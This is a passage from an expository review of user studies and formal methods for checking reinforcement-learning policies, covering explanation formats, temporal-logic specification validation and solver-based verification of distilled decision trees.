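Towers and colleagues used the goal task to compare four kinds of explanation. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and an energy pill makes the ghosts edible for a short time. The researchers trained four agents in the same game with different rewards:

- Eat dots: +1 for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: +1 for each pill or ghost.
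- Survive: +0.5 for each time step without losing a life.
- Lose a life: −0.5 for each time step alive, so the best strategy is to die quickly.

The 100 participants were recruited online in North America and the UK. They saw a moment from the game with an explanation of an agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. The explanation was one of four kinds: a video of what the agent did from a similar position during training, a text and chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 time steps, a sentence describing its next action, or a saliency map. Each person answered four questions with each kind, giving 400 answers per kind. The four goals came up equally often, so guessing would be right 25% of the time on average, even for people who favoured one answer.

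| Explanation | Accuracy | Accuracy when confident or very confident | Average rating for understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

Videos of the agents' behaviour were by far the best explanation, but participants who watched them still got the goal wrong almost half the time. They were most accurate with the agent that hunted pills and ghosts (69.3%) and least accurate with the one that ate dots (40.5%), which they often mistook for the first. The videos don't show how the network decides, and a reviewer who has rollouts already has something similar.

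Participants shown the expected rewards identified the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time and were close to chance on the other three. Towers and colleagues attribute the difference to this being the only agent with negative rewards, so participants just had to notice the minus sign.

When a sentence described the agent's next action, participants scored 46.5% on the surviving agent and were again near chance on the rest. The right baseline for the surviving agent is higher than 25% because participants chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers (36%). They would have been right on about 36% of the survival questions even if they had learned nothing from the sentence. About half of their apparent lead over chance on that goal therefore comes from choosing "survive" more often than the other answers.

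The saliency maps misled people. For all four goals, the most common answer was wrong. For example, they most often mistook the agent that was trying to die for one that was eating dots. Participants presumably assumed that the highlighted parts of the screen mattered to the network for the same reasons they would matter to a person.

### Which explanations beat guessing?

A score slightly above 25% may be due to luck. If people guess on 400 independent questions, the standard error of their accuracy is √(0.25 × 0.75/400), or about 2.2 percentage points, so they would score between about 20.7% and 29.3% roughly 95% of the time. The results for the next action (28.7%) and the saliency map (22.5%) are inside that range. The result for expected rewards (34.9%) is more than four standard errors above chance, and the result for the video is almost thirteen standard errors above.

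Towers and colleagues nevertheless conclude that only one explanation beat guessing. This is right if it means beating guessing on every goal, as their discussion specifies, but their abstract is less clear, and two explanations beat guessing on the pooled scores. One of the two was the expected-rewards explanation. Without the agent that was trying to lose a life, its average accuracy falls to about 30%, less than two standard errors above chance for the remaining 300 answers. Much of its success thus depended on one minus sign, which would not help people tell apart agents whose rewards are all positive.

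The calculation also treats all 400 answers as independent, although they came from 100 people. Someone who misunderstood the chart probably got several questions wrong for the same reason. If ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person, having four answers per person multiplies the variance of the average score by 1 + 3ρ. At ρ = 0.2, the standard error rises from 2.2 to 2.7 points. If each person's four answers were all right or all wrong together, the standard error would be 4.3 points, and 34.9% would still be 2.3 standard errors above chance. The larger standard error makes the 28.7% for the next action even less convincing.

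Answers to the same question are also related. Five people answered each question, and a confusing picture may have confused all five. Hase and Bansal account for both problems with a bootstrap. They repeatedly draw random samples of participants and questions from their data, recalculate the result each time, and use the spread of results to measure the uncertainty.

A blind guess is also a weak baseline. Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a plain description of the agent's next action can sometimes serve as the no-explanation condition, and the study includes one. The chart of expected rewards scored only about 6 points higher than that description, with a standard error of roughly 3.3 if the answers were independent. This is weak evidence that the chart was any better. The video's 24-point lead holds under any of these calculations.

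The study has other limits. Some participants said the task or the explanations confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening comprehension questions. The agents sometimes played badly, which may have made their goals harder to identify. The participants were members of the public, and engineers might do better. Most importantly for readable policies, all four explanations were of neural networks, so the results don't show how well people would do with a decision tree or a program.

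### Confidence and the feeling of understanding

Calibration is the match between a person's confidence and how often that person is right. If a well-calibrated reviewer is 80% sure of each of 50 answers, about 40 will be right. A reviewer who guesses at random on four-choice questions and reports 25% confidence each time is also well calibrated, so testers need to report accuracy too. Calibration matters because a reviewer who is confidently wrong will see no need to run more tests.

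Towers and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in words, from "very unconfident" to "very confident", which is too vague to measure calibration exactly. But participants were clearly overconfident, since they were confident or very confident in 859 of 1,600 answers and only about 38% of those were right. Confidence was informative with the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. With the next action in words, "very confident" answers were right only 21% of the time.

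Participants' ratings of their own understanding were no better a guide to their accuracy. They gave the next-action sentence and the video almost the same rating, but were little more than half as accurate with the sentence. They rated the expected rewards lowest, although their accuracy with them was the second highest. Hase and Bansal likewise found no evidence that people were more accurate with explanations they rated highly. For film reviews, they estimate that a rating one point higher on a seven-point scale is associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so a modest relationship remains possible.

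Response times are easy to record, but a slow answer may mean that a person is thinking carefully or is confused. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, right answers took longer than wrong ones when the explanation gave the next action in words, but not with the other explanations. Response time matters more when testing operators than when testing reviewers.

Researchers can reasonably defend their use of satisfaction scales. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents a well-known scale and defines satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand. Eight volunteers used the scale to rate explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. Good explanations averaged 42.75, while deliberately bad ones, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and mistakes, averaged 30.00. This small trial suggests that the scale can detect a poor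 explanation, but it does not show whether people would also give a low rating to one that was fluent, detailed and wrong.

In *Measures for explainable AI*, the same researchers acknowledge that people can be satisfied when their understanding is flawed. They recommend using the scale alongside tests of understanding and performance, not in place of them. They also advise testers who use prediction tasks to ask people how confident they are in their predictions and why they made them.

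Self-reports still help predict whether people will use an explanation at all, since reviewers may skip a chart they find exhausting even if they could learn a lot from it. Comments can reveal that participants misunderstood the instructions. Testers who compare ratings with accuracy, as Gyevnar and Towers recommend, can also find explanations that leave people confident but wrong, which may be worse than no explanation.

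The meaning of participants' self-reports depends on whether they already know their scores. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants learned how accurate they had been before they rated the explanations. This made their opinions better informed, but the ratings may partly reflect how pleased they were with their scores. To measure calibration, a tester has to ask participants how confident they are before telling them their scores.

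Ratings of trust similarly need to be compared with how often each agent's decisions are good. Qian and colleagues show people clips of agents playing under the original policy and under a readable one, and ask how much they trust each agent's decisions on a five-point scale. They call this a trust calibration task, but without that comparison the ratings only show how much people trust each agent.

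## What trials of trees, programs and verbal explanations found

Few researchers have compared people given a policy in one form with people given it in another. The conclusions such a trial can support depend on how the groups' materials differed. Comparing a tree with a network tests readability. If everyone has the same readable policy and only the presentation varies, the trial tests layout or wording. If one group has facts that the other lacks, its better score may only mean that the facts were useful.

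### A tree against a network

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) compared readable policies with a neural network. Fifteen people answered an online questionnaire about the cart-pole balancing task. Each person received a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network, worked out by hand what each would do in five states, and rated how interpretable and usable each was.

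Participants rated the tree and the list as much more agreeable to work through than the network, and they finished faster with them. Both differences were statistically significant despite the small sample (p < 0.0001 for each overall test). The researchers' hypotheses concerned ratings and speed, not accuracy, so the trial does not show that people made fewer mistakes with the tree.

Silva and colleagues also simplified the network to make it easier for participants. They reduced each weight to one of two values and removed the nonlinear functions that neurons normally apply to their sums. Without those functions, several layers of weighted sums are equivalent to a single weighted sum for each action, so participants were in effect working through a linear policy like the MountainCar formulas, but in more steps.

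This simplification improved the network's results. When participants saw the full version afterwards, they consistently said they would have abandoned the task, so a real network would have done even worse. But no reviewer would work through a network by hand. To find out what it does in some state, they would run it in that state, which takes a fraction of a second. In practice, reviewers choose between reading a tree and running a network, and this trial did not compare those.

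Ease of reading also doesn't indicate how well a policy performs. The cart-pole tree averaged 499.5 points out of 500, but the rule list averaged 414. In LunarLander, converting the best trained tree into a readable one cut its score from 98 to −88, while the network scored 88.

### One policy in four formats

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, ran a larger trial in which everyone had the same policy. They recruited 231 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The policy drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway, and it was a tree with three levels of tests, or seven tests in all. Each participant saw it in one of four formats:

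- Tree: a diagram.
- Basic text: a paragraph generated from the tree by a template.
- Modified text: the same content in simpler words, with indentation.
- Program: a set of if-else statements.

Participants first watched a one-minute video in which the car either reached a finish line or crashed, depending on their group. They then watched four eight-second clips, chose what the car would do next from five options, such as moving right and speeding up, and rated their confidence in each answer. Finally, they answered the same four questions with the policy in front of them and completed a survey.

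| Measure | Type | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with the policy in view | Accuracy | Tree above both texts |
| Improvement, weighted by confidence | Accuracy and confidence | Tree and program above modified text |
| Perceived usefulness | Opinion | Modified text above tree and program |
| Ease of use | Opinion | Tree and both texts above program |
| Intention to use | Opinion | Modified text above program |
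| Trust | Opinion | None |

The researchers estimated that people with the tree answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than people with the modified text, and about 1.1 more than people with the basic text.

The weighted measure scores each round by adding a person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1, for each right answer and subtracting it for each wrong one. The result is the later score minus the score from the first round, before the person had seen the policy. Someone who is moderately confident (0.6) throughout and goes from two right answers to four improves by 2.4. The tree's lead over the modified text was 2.5, about the same amount, and the program's was 1.4. This measure also rises when people become surer of answers they already had right, so the plain count is better evidence of understanding.

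No group answered the questions twice without seeing the policy, so some of the improvement may come from watching the clips again. This doesn't affect the comparison between formats, because everyone had the same practice.

All four formats were readable and contained the same tests and actions. The trial therefore supports drawing a small policy as a tree, but it does not show that readable policies are better than networks. It also may not apply to trees that present logical specifications, which describe what a system must do rather than how it chooses an action.

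### Why people preferred a format that helped them less

Participants found the modified text more useful than the tree, although they predicted the car's actions less accurately with it. Tambwekar and Gombolay did not test why, but the survey's wording may be one reason. It asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "Using this explainable agent will improve my performance", which are about using the car and its explanations in general. Someone could reasonably agree even if they hadn't found the text much help with four video clips.

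Prose is also familiar, so it feels easy to read, but applying it takes more work because the reader has to find the sentences that fit the situation. In a tree, each answer rules out a branch, and the reader reaches the action after three answers. A program has the same structure, but its notation put some people off, and one participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task.

Among people with little computer science experience, the modified text did relatively better on the weighted measure against both the tree and the program. More experienced participants had a weaker preference for text over programs. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any such experience, and they rated it themselves, so the trial provides little evidence about which format would suit engineers.

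People whose opening video showed the car crashing had a less favourable attitude to it than people who saw it finish, but they used the policy to make predictions just as well. A reviewer's opinion of a policy may similarly depend on which rollout they watch first.

### Explanations written by a language model

A tree with seven tests fits easily on a page, but larger ones don't, so a language model could explain just the part that matters in a given state. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use DAgger to distil the policy into a decision tree. They then extract the decision path, which is the series of tests that leads to the action in that state. They give a language model this path and a description of the task, and ask it for an explanation.

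They tested this in a simulated search-and-rescue mission in a grid of 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats the victims. Twenty-nine university students watched an agent move, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. In separate questions, they chose the more helpful of two explanations. The table shows the results for explanations based on decision paths.

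| Compared with | Accuracy of predictions | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Higher | Not tested |
| The same path put into words by a template | Higher | Preferred |
| A language model given sample states and actions but no path | Higher | No significant difference |
| A human expert's explanation | No significant difference | Expert's preferred |

All three improvements in accuracy were statistically significant, with the odds of a right answer between 4 and 18 times higher. Zhang and colleagues match these figures to the comparisons differently in the main text and the appendix, so it is unclear which belongs to which. The main text gives odds 4 times higher than with no explanation and 18 times higher than with the template, which would suggest that people did worse with the template than with no explanation. The appendix gives 14 and 4, which would suggest that the template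 helped. It is therefore unclear from this trial whether reading the bare rules helped.

The language model reworded the rules and also drew inferences from them. For example, if a path tests only whether rooms are unexplored, although rubble is in view, the model can infer that the agent plans to explore before it clears anything. People reading the template had to infer this themselves. The advantage over the template may come from this inference, from better wording or from both.

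The similar results for the expert's explanations are weak evidence that the two are equally good. The comparison depends on 16 cases in which a participant was right with one explanation and wrong with the other. The reported p-value of 0.455 corresponds to a split of 10 to 6. The split would have had to be at least 13 to 3 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either.

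Participants' preferences again didn't match their accuracy. They liked explanations written without a decision path about as much as those written with one, although their predictions were much less accurate without the path. In interviews, some said they knew the explanations without a path didn't match the agent's strategy, but accepted them because they might be valid for some other policy.

Explanations of this kind can make a bad policy look sensible. In a separate check, an expert graded GPT-4's explanations of an agent that followed a fixed route and ignored both victims and rubble. When given the decision path, GPT-4 identified this strategy in 80% of cases. When given sample states and actions instead, it did so in only 5% and otherwise tended to assume the agent was trying to rescue people. GPT-4 is several generations old and current models may do better, but a reviewer should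 still test any such system on a policy known to be bad.

Readers may not catch these errors. Participants marked statements they thought were false or illogical, and their marks had no significant relationship with the real errors. The data are too imprecise to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that people cannot reliably detect false statements in explanations. The odds ratio was 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 10, so participants could have been quite good at spotting errors or unable to spot them.

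### When one group has more information

Earlier trials mostly gave people extra information alongside a network's behaviour. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a two-hour laboratory study of 124 people, which excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. At 14 points in a simple strategy game, participants predicted which of four areas a tank controlled by neural networks would attack, then saw what it did.

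A control group saw only the game, while the other groups also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. Reward bars show how much of each kind of reward the agent expects from an action, such as points for destroying an enemy fort or penalties for damaging a friendly town. At the end, participants described in writing how the agent made decisions, and the researchers graded their descriptions. Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group.

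The explanations helped less with predictions. Participants predicted each move before seeing its explanation, so they could use only what they had learned earlier, and their accuracy did not improve over the session. At three of the 14 points, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together, apparently because some people were overwhelmed. No group did better than guessing when the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, although reviewers most need help with surprising choices like this.

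The reward bars did help some participants find a fault. The agent predicted heavy penalties for hitting its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. It had sometimes attacked at random during training, and its predictions still allowed for such accidents after the random attacks had stopped. Eight participants noticed this. All of them had seen the reward bars, though they were only about one in eight of the people who had. The fault would have been hard to see from the game alone, because the agent never seemed to attack a friendly unit when it had another option. A distilled tree that gives only actions would not have shown it either.

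*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* applies the idea of added information to teams of robots, each of which has its own policy and sees only its surroundings. Its method combines the robots' separate task records from one run into a single diagram. Suppose one robot does task A and then C, another does B and then C, and C needs both robots. The diagram has arrows from A to C and from B to C but none between A and B, because the records do not show whether A or B came first.

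In the first of two studies, 20 participants answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another. They saw either a summary based on these diagrams or a separate chart for each robot. On average, they answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the summary and 3.1 with the charts. They had already learned their scores when they rated the two formats, but they rated the summary higher on only one of seven scales, completeness.

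In the second study, 21 participants read answers to questions about when robots do a task, why they don't, and what they do next. The new method's answers separated conditions that must hold from those that may need to hold, while the older method's answers listed only the first kind. Participants predicted more accurately with the new answers for all three types of question, and rated them higher on all seven scales.

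The older methods, which the researchers had adapted from work on single agents, left out much of the information about how the robots work together. The studies show that people do better with this information, but they don't test readability. Each summary diagram also covers only one run. With nine robots and seven tasks, a diagram has 8 nodes and the separate charts have 534, but the charts cover 100 runs, each of which produced a different diagram. The study's participants saw the three most frequent plans, so a reviewer using the same display could miss a rare but dangerous one.

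### One tree and nothing to compare it with

In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) tested 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, who should be closer to real reviewers. Participants received a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man, worked out its action in four trials and then rated their trust in it. The researchers also recorded accuracy and response time. Qian and colleagues used almost the same design with 50 participants to study their own method, ReShap.

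Participants in both studies saw only one readable format, so even a perfect score could not show that a tree is easier to understand than a formula or a program. Qian and Zhao acknowledge this limitation.

A high score would not show that people understood the agent either, because the tree's inputs, like those of the ReShap tree, are numbers with no known meaning. Qian and Zhao also counted an answer as right if it matched the tree, even if the original network would have acted differently. They fitted the tree to just 36 states on the boundaries between actions, so the tree and the network could easily differ elsewhere.

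### From predicting an action to approving a policy

None of these trials asked participants to approve or reject a policy. Most asked them to predict what an agent would do next, which a person can do perfectly without knowing whether the agent is safe. In the highway trial, the same policy drove both the car that finished and the car that crashed. A participant who answered all seven tests perfectly would know how the car reacts to surrounding traffic, but not how often that traffic leads to a crash. To estimate the crash rate, a reviewer needs many rollouts or an analysis that includes the other cars.

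The policies were also small. The highway tree has seven tests, while the tree that played Pong perfectly has 384. Size may matter little for predicting one action, which only requires following a single path through the tree, but a reviewer who wants to know whether a car ever changes lanes into another vehicle may have to check every leaf. The closest any trial came to that kind of question was asking whether one robot task must always come before another, and the summary in that trial already listed the ordering rules.

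Most participants were students or members of the public who had never seen the format. Those in Tambwekar and Gombolay's study finished it in 18 minutes on average. Professional reviewers could spend days on a policy and learn an unfamiliar notation, which might reduce or remove the tree's advantage. They would also have firmer expectations of how a robot should behave, and the surprising moves in the strategy game suggest that such expectations can be hard to correct.

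A team that already has a readable policy can test formats on its own reviewers. It should choose the format that helps them answer questions about the states that matter most accurately, even if they prefer another. These trials are much less useful to a team deciding whether to require a readable policy at all. To inform that decision, researchers would need to give some reviewers rollouts and others the same rollouts plus the tree, include policies with known faults, and compare which policies each group approves.

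## Checking a policy against a written requirement

The trials of trees and verbal explanations gave participants no standard for approving a policy. If engineers write that standard as a specification in formal logic, a program can verify the policy against it, but someone still has to validate the specification. Two experiments have tested how well people do this, with discouraging results.

### Always, eventually, and by how much

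Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how things change over time. Its older form, linear temporal logic, describes a sequence of steps at which simple statements, such as "the robot is in the kitchen", are either true or false. Signal temporal logic adds measured quantities and explicit time limits. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, build its formulas from comparisons, such as whether a robot is within range of the wifi router. Engineers join the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", and place them in time with three operators:

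- always[a, b] p: p holds at every moment from a to b.
- eventually[a, b] p: p holds at some moment from a to b.
- p until[a, b] q: q holds at some moment from a to b, and p holds at every moment before that.

Suppose a robot on a grid has to get past a motionless guard. It wins if it reaches a goal within 30 steps and never comes within one square of the guard, a rule taken from an experiment by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), *STL: Still Tricky Logic*. An engineer writes this specification:

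```
eventually[0, 30] (distance to goal <= 0.5)
and
always[0, 20] (distance to guard >= 2)
```

In words, the robot must reach the goal within 30 steps, and keep at least two squares from the guard during steps 0 to 20. Here are five moments from one run:

| Step | Distance to guard | Distance to goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 5 | 9 |
| 20 | 3 | 7 |
| 25 | 0 | 4 |
| 29 | 4 | 0 |

The run meets the specification, but the robot loses the game by touching the guard at step 25, five steps after the distance rule stops applying. A program can quickly check that the specification permits this run. To validate the specification itself, someone has to think of runs like this one, which it permits but nobody wants.

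Signal temporal logic also gives each run a satisfaction margin, called robustness in the research literature. For a single comparison, the margin is how far the quantity lies on the right side of its threshold. "Always" takes the lowest margin in its interval, because one lapse breaks the rule, and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of its two parts, and "not" reverses the sign. If the robot's closest distance to the guard during steps 0 to 20 is 3 squares, the margin for that part is 3 − 2 = 1. The margin for the goal is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the whole run scores 0.5, and any positive score means the run complies.

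If the engineer changes the 20 to 30, the same run scores −2 and fails. This change is slightly too strict, because it also restricts the robot after it has reached the goal. "Keep two squares from the guard until you reach the goal" is closer to the rules of the game, although the distance requirement then does not apply at the moment of arrival, which would matter if the goal were next to the guard.

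### Sixty-two people judge specifications

The capture-the-flag experiment by Siu and colleagues tested this kind of validation. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without meeting a red robot, and the red robots did not move. After some practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 specifications, drawn from a pool of 60, and chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan it permits wins.
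- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because it permits a plan that loses.

Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They earned money for each right answer, with a bonus for the best scores. On average, they answered 13.6 of 30 questions correctly (45%), with a standard deviation of 6.1. People tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy, which suggests that the notation was not the main difficulty.

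The pattern of mistakes is more worrying than the average. Participants were right more often than not when a specification was valid, but usually wrong when it allowed the blue team to lose (Cohen's d of 0.82 and −1.12, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large). Someone guessing at random among the three possible answers would also usually be wrong, so the second result alone proves little. But participants did much better when the right answer was "valid", which points to a bias towards approving. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped looking once they had found one winning plan.

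This is the opposite of what a safety review needs. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a good specification wastes some of the team's time, but one who wrongly approves a bad specification lets through every policy that exploits the gap in it.

People who were more familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, scored somewhat higher, but the correlation was only 0.28. The 13 participants who counted as familiar were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. The other 49 were only slightly more confident when they were right. A manager therefore could not use either group's confidence to decide which approvals to check again.

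Longer and more deeply nested specifications were not significantly harder. But they contained 17 to 49 symbols, and the researchers point out that all but the simplest mobile robots would need more elaborate rules.

The researchers surveyed 25 earlier papers and found that none had tested its claims about readability on outsiders, and that there was little other support for those claims. Three of the papers cited social science research, but none built that research into its method.

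### Making people construct examples

If people approve too readily because they stop at the first good plan, making them look for more plans might help. Hurley and colleagues tested this with 55 adults, using the guard game. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. A control group answered without any extra steps. The other participants had to draw three permitted winning runs on the grid before answering "valid", or one permitted losing run before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, software checked each run and rejected any that broke the specification.

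| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No runs required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Runs required, not checked | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Runs required, checked by software | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not significant. Participants who constructed runs spent about twice as long for no detectable gain. But the groups were small. Excluding eight people who had given up on the task left 13 in the control group and 15 in the group with checked runs. Calculated from the reported spreads, the 95% confidence interval for the five-point difference between these two groups is about −6 to +16 points, so the exercise might have helped moderately even though the difference was not significant.

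The runs people drew explain part of the difficulty. In the group without checks, 34% of the drawn runs broke the specification they were meant to illustrate. Yet when a specification was invalid, the people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn runs that complied. Someone can follow the instructions by drawing three permitted winning runs and still learn almost nothing about the thousands of other permitted runs, any one of which could be a losing run that makes the specification invalid.

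One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, and then checking whether it could still run out of time. Validation requires this kind of search for failures. Hurley and colleagues suggest that lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who look for loopholes professionally, might do better than lay people or experts in logic.

The two studies' scores of 45% and 65% can't show whether people improved, because the tests differed. Siu and colleagues offered three answers, so guessing would score 33%, while Hurley and colleagues offered two, so guessing would score 50%. The later study also used a different game and longer specifications (43 to 97 symbols), and left out the people who gave up. Its participants were not significantly more accurate on valid specifications than on invalid ones, so it did not reproduce the bias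 towards approving. The evidence for that bias therefore comes mainly from the capture-the-flag experiment, along with a similar pattern that Siu and colleagues found when they reanalysed older data.

### In defence of specifications

The task in both experiments was very demanding because participants had to foresee every run a specification permitted to call it valid. Most uses of a specification require much less. For example, an engineer investigating a crash needs to know whether one recorded run broke a rule, and a program can check that.

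The specifications were also harder to read than they had to be. Hurley and colleagues deliberately wrote theirs with fixed grid coordinates, because stating the rule as a distance from the guard would have made the task too easy. Participants had to work out from the map which squares were near the guard. An engineer writing a requirement by hand would state the distance. Fixed numbers are more typical of specifications that a program has learned from examples, so the experiments are more relevant to claims about learned specifications. Siu and colleagues quote one that sets different conditions depending on whether a quantity z stays below 1.69 between times 470 and 491.

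Participants also had no background knowledge to draw on. Someone who has run warehouse robots for ten years knows which situations cause trouble and would check those first, but nobody could learn an invented game that well in a single session. Siu and colleagues review earlier research on another specification language, which found that years of experience predicted accurate reading better than the type of training did. People have also done better on other tasks. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents*, a 2025 study of a tool called ASQ-IT, found that people with no training in logic could use an interface to phrase temporal-logic queries about an agent and could understand the video clips it returned.

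These are good reasons not to treat 45% or 65% as a professional reviewer's accuracy, but they do not show that professionals do well. The winning rule in both games was also far simpler than "complete the delivery safely". Anyone who relies on expert validation should test the experts, for instance by mixing specifications with known gaps into their workload.

### How people misread temporal logic

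Some mistakes happen because the reader misunderstands the formula, before any foresight is needed. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began studying this after a robotics talk whose short introduction to linear temporal logic contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They wrote questions based on 90 students' answers, then gave those questions to another 57 students, 29 researchers who had used the logic before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

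Several misreadings kept coming back. Here they are, mostly restated for a robot at a crossing:

| Formula | How people misread it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| wait until green | The robot waits as long as the light is not green, perhaps forever | The light must turn green at some point |
| wait until green | The robot must stop waiting once the light is green | The robot may go on waiting |
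| if red, then stop | The robot stops whenever the light is red | The rule covers only the first step, unless "always" comes before it |
| eventually (red, and never red again) | The light is red exactly once | The light may turn red many times before the last time |

About half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11 who reasoned aloud, made the first misreading when translating formulas into English. Two of the researchers did too. People in formal methods have made the last misreading, and it has appeared in a published robotics paper.

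Writing formulas was harder than reading them. The two groups of students were wrong 23% and 24% of the time when translating formulas into English, and the researchers 15%. Both groups of students were wrong 47% of the time when translating English into formulas, and the researchers 28%. The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Specialists can make such mistakes in print too. The appendix to Hurley and colleagues' paper defines "until" with its two parts reversed, though this didn't affect the experiment, which didn't use the operator.

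These questions were easier than validation because they concerned short formulas and, in one part of the study, single runs. They also had no practical setting, and participants could not try out their formulas. However, trying out a formula doesn't always expose a misreading. For example, an engineer may believe that "if red, then stop" covers the whole journey, but the software checks only the first step, finds nothing wrong there and reports success.

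Language models can now translate English requirements into temporal logic, which may prevent some slips, but someone still has to read the formula to confirm that the translation is right. A sensible precaution is to have software generate a few runs that satisfy the formula and a few that narrowly fail it, then ask the person who wrote the requirement whether each run should pass.

### What software can check

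Software can keep checking a policy after a person would tire or settle for the first good plan. Given the policy, a specification and a description of the world, it can sometimes prove that no run will violate the specification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) surveys the methods that researchers have applied to learned robot policies. These methods differ in which requirements they can handle and how much information they need.

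| Method | Requirements it can check | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Almost anything in temporal logic | A version of the world with a finite number of states | Few real settings fit such a model, and the number of states explodes |
| Reachability analysis | Mostly "reach this region and avoid that one" | Usually an accurate model of how the robot moves | Most demonstrations are small and simulated |
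| Certificate functions | Staying in a safe region, or settling at a target | A mathematical function whose existence implies the property | A certificate learned from data may be wrong |
| Falsification | Any rule that software can score on a run | A way of running the policy | Finding no violation proves nothing |

Reachability analysis computes every state a system could reach from a set of starting states, such as every place a robot could get to, and checks that none of them is forbidden. Exact calculation is rarely possible, so the software overestimates the set. If even the overestimated set contains no forbidden states, the policy is safe in the model. If it does contain some, the policy may be unsafe or the overestimate may just be too large.

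Falsification searches for a single run that breaks the rule, often by steering towards runs that satisfy it by smaller and smaller margins. It doesn't prove that the policy always follows the rule, but it is the most practical choice for a complicated robot. "Found no violations" can describe either a proof or an unsuccessful search, so a reviewer should ask which one the tool carried out.

### One query, step by step

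The tree that Bastani and colleagues distilled for a simplified Pong shows how a proof works. The tree has 31 nodes and moves a paddle along the bottom of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high. The other three sides are walls. The state consists of the ball's two coordinates, its two velocities, and the paddle's position. The requirement is that the paddle is under the ball whenever the ball reaches the bottom.

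1. Turn "never" into something finite. The ball starts in the top half of the screen. If it always gets back to the top half, whatever its starting state, then it will do so again from there, and the game never ends. At its lowest vertical speed of 1 unit per step, the ball needs at most 40 steps to go down and up again, so the software only has to consider 40 steps.
2. Describe one step. Between bounces the ball moves in a straight line, and each leaf of the tree prescribes one paddle movement. The set of states therefore divides into regions, in each of which a simple linear formula gives the next state.
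3. Chain 40 copies of that description together, with the state after each step feeding into the next.
4. Add the opposite of what the policy should do, namely that the ball starts in the top half and is not there at any of the 40 steps.
5. Ask a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of constraints, whether any starting state fits all of this. If one does, it is a counterexample. If none can, the requirement is proved for every starting state, including the infinitely many that no test would try.

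The solver returned a counterexample showing that the tree's oscillating paddle can miss a ball near the edge of the screen. The earlier test games had not revealed this fault. Bastani and colleagues then found the region in which the tree chose a bad action and added a test at the top of the tree to choose a safer one there. When they reran the query, the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

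Another repair was to leave the tree alone and make the paddle slightly longer. This worked equally well because the proof concerns the policy and its environment together.

### Why small trees are easier to check

A tree of 31 nodes has 16 leaves, so it divides the states into 16 flat-sided regions and assigns one action to each. The solver can check each region using simple inequalities. Many neural networks also consist of linear pieces, because their neurons are either off or pass on a weighted sum. But a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has 128 neurons that can each be on or off, which gives up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, and the solver has to establish that most of them never occur.

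This advantage doesn't depend on whether a person can read the tree. Bastani and colleagues checked how far a Pong state could change before the policy changed its action. The check took under three seconds per state for a tree of 769 nodes, which few people would read. They compared it with a leading network checker from 2018, which took up to 11 minutes for a separately trained network and ran out of time on one state in five.

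A proof about a distilled tree doesn't carry over to the network it imitates. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) avoids this problem by converting a network into a tree that behaves identically, and reports much shorter verification times on two benchmark tasks. A team that must deploy a network could use this conversion to check it faster.

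### What a proof assumes

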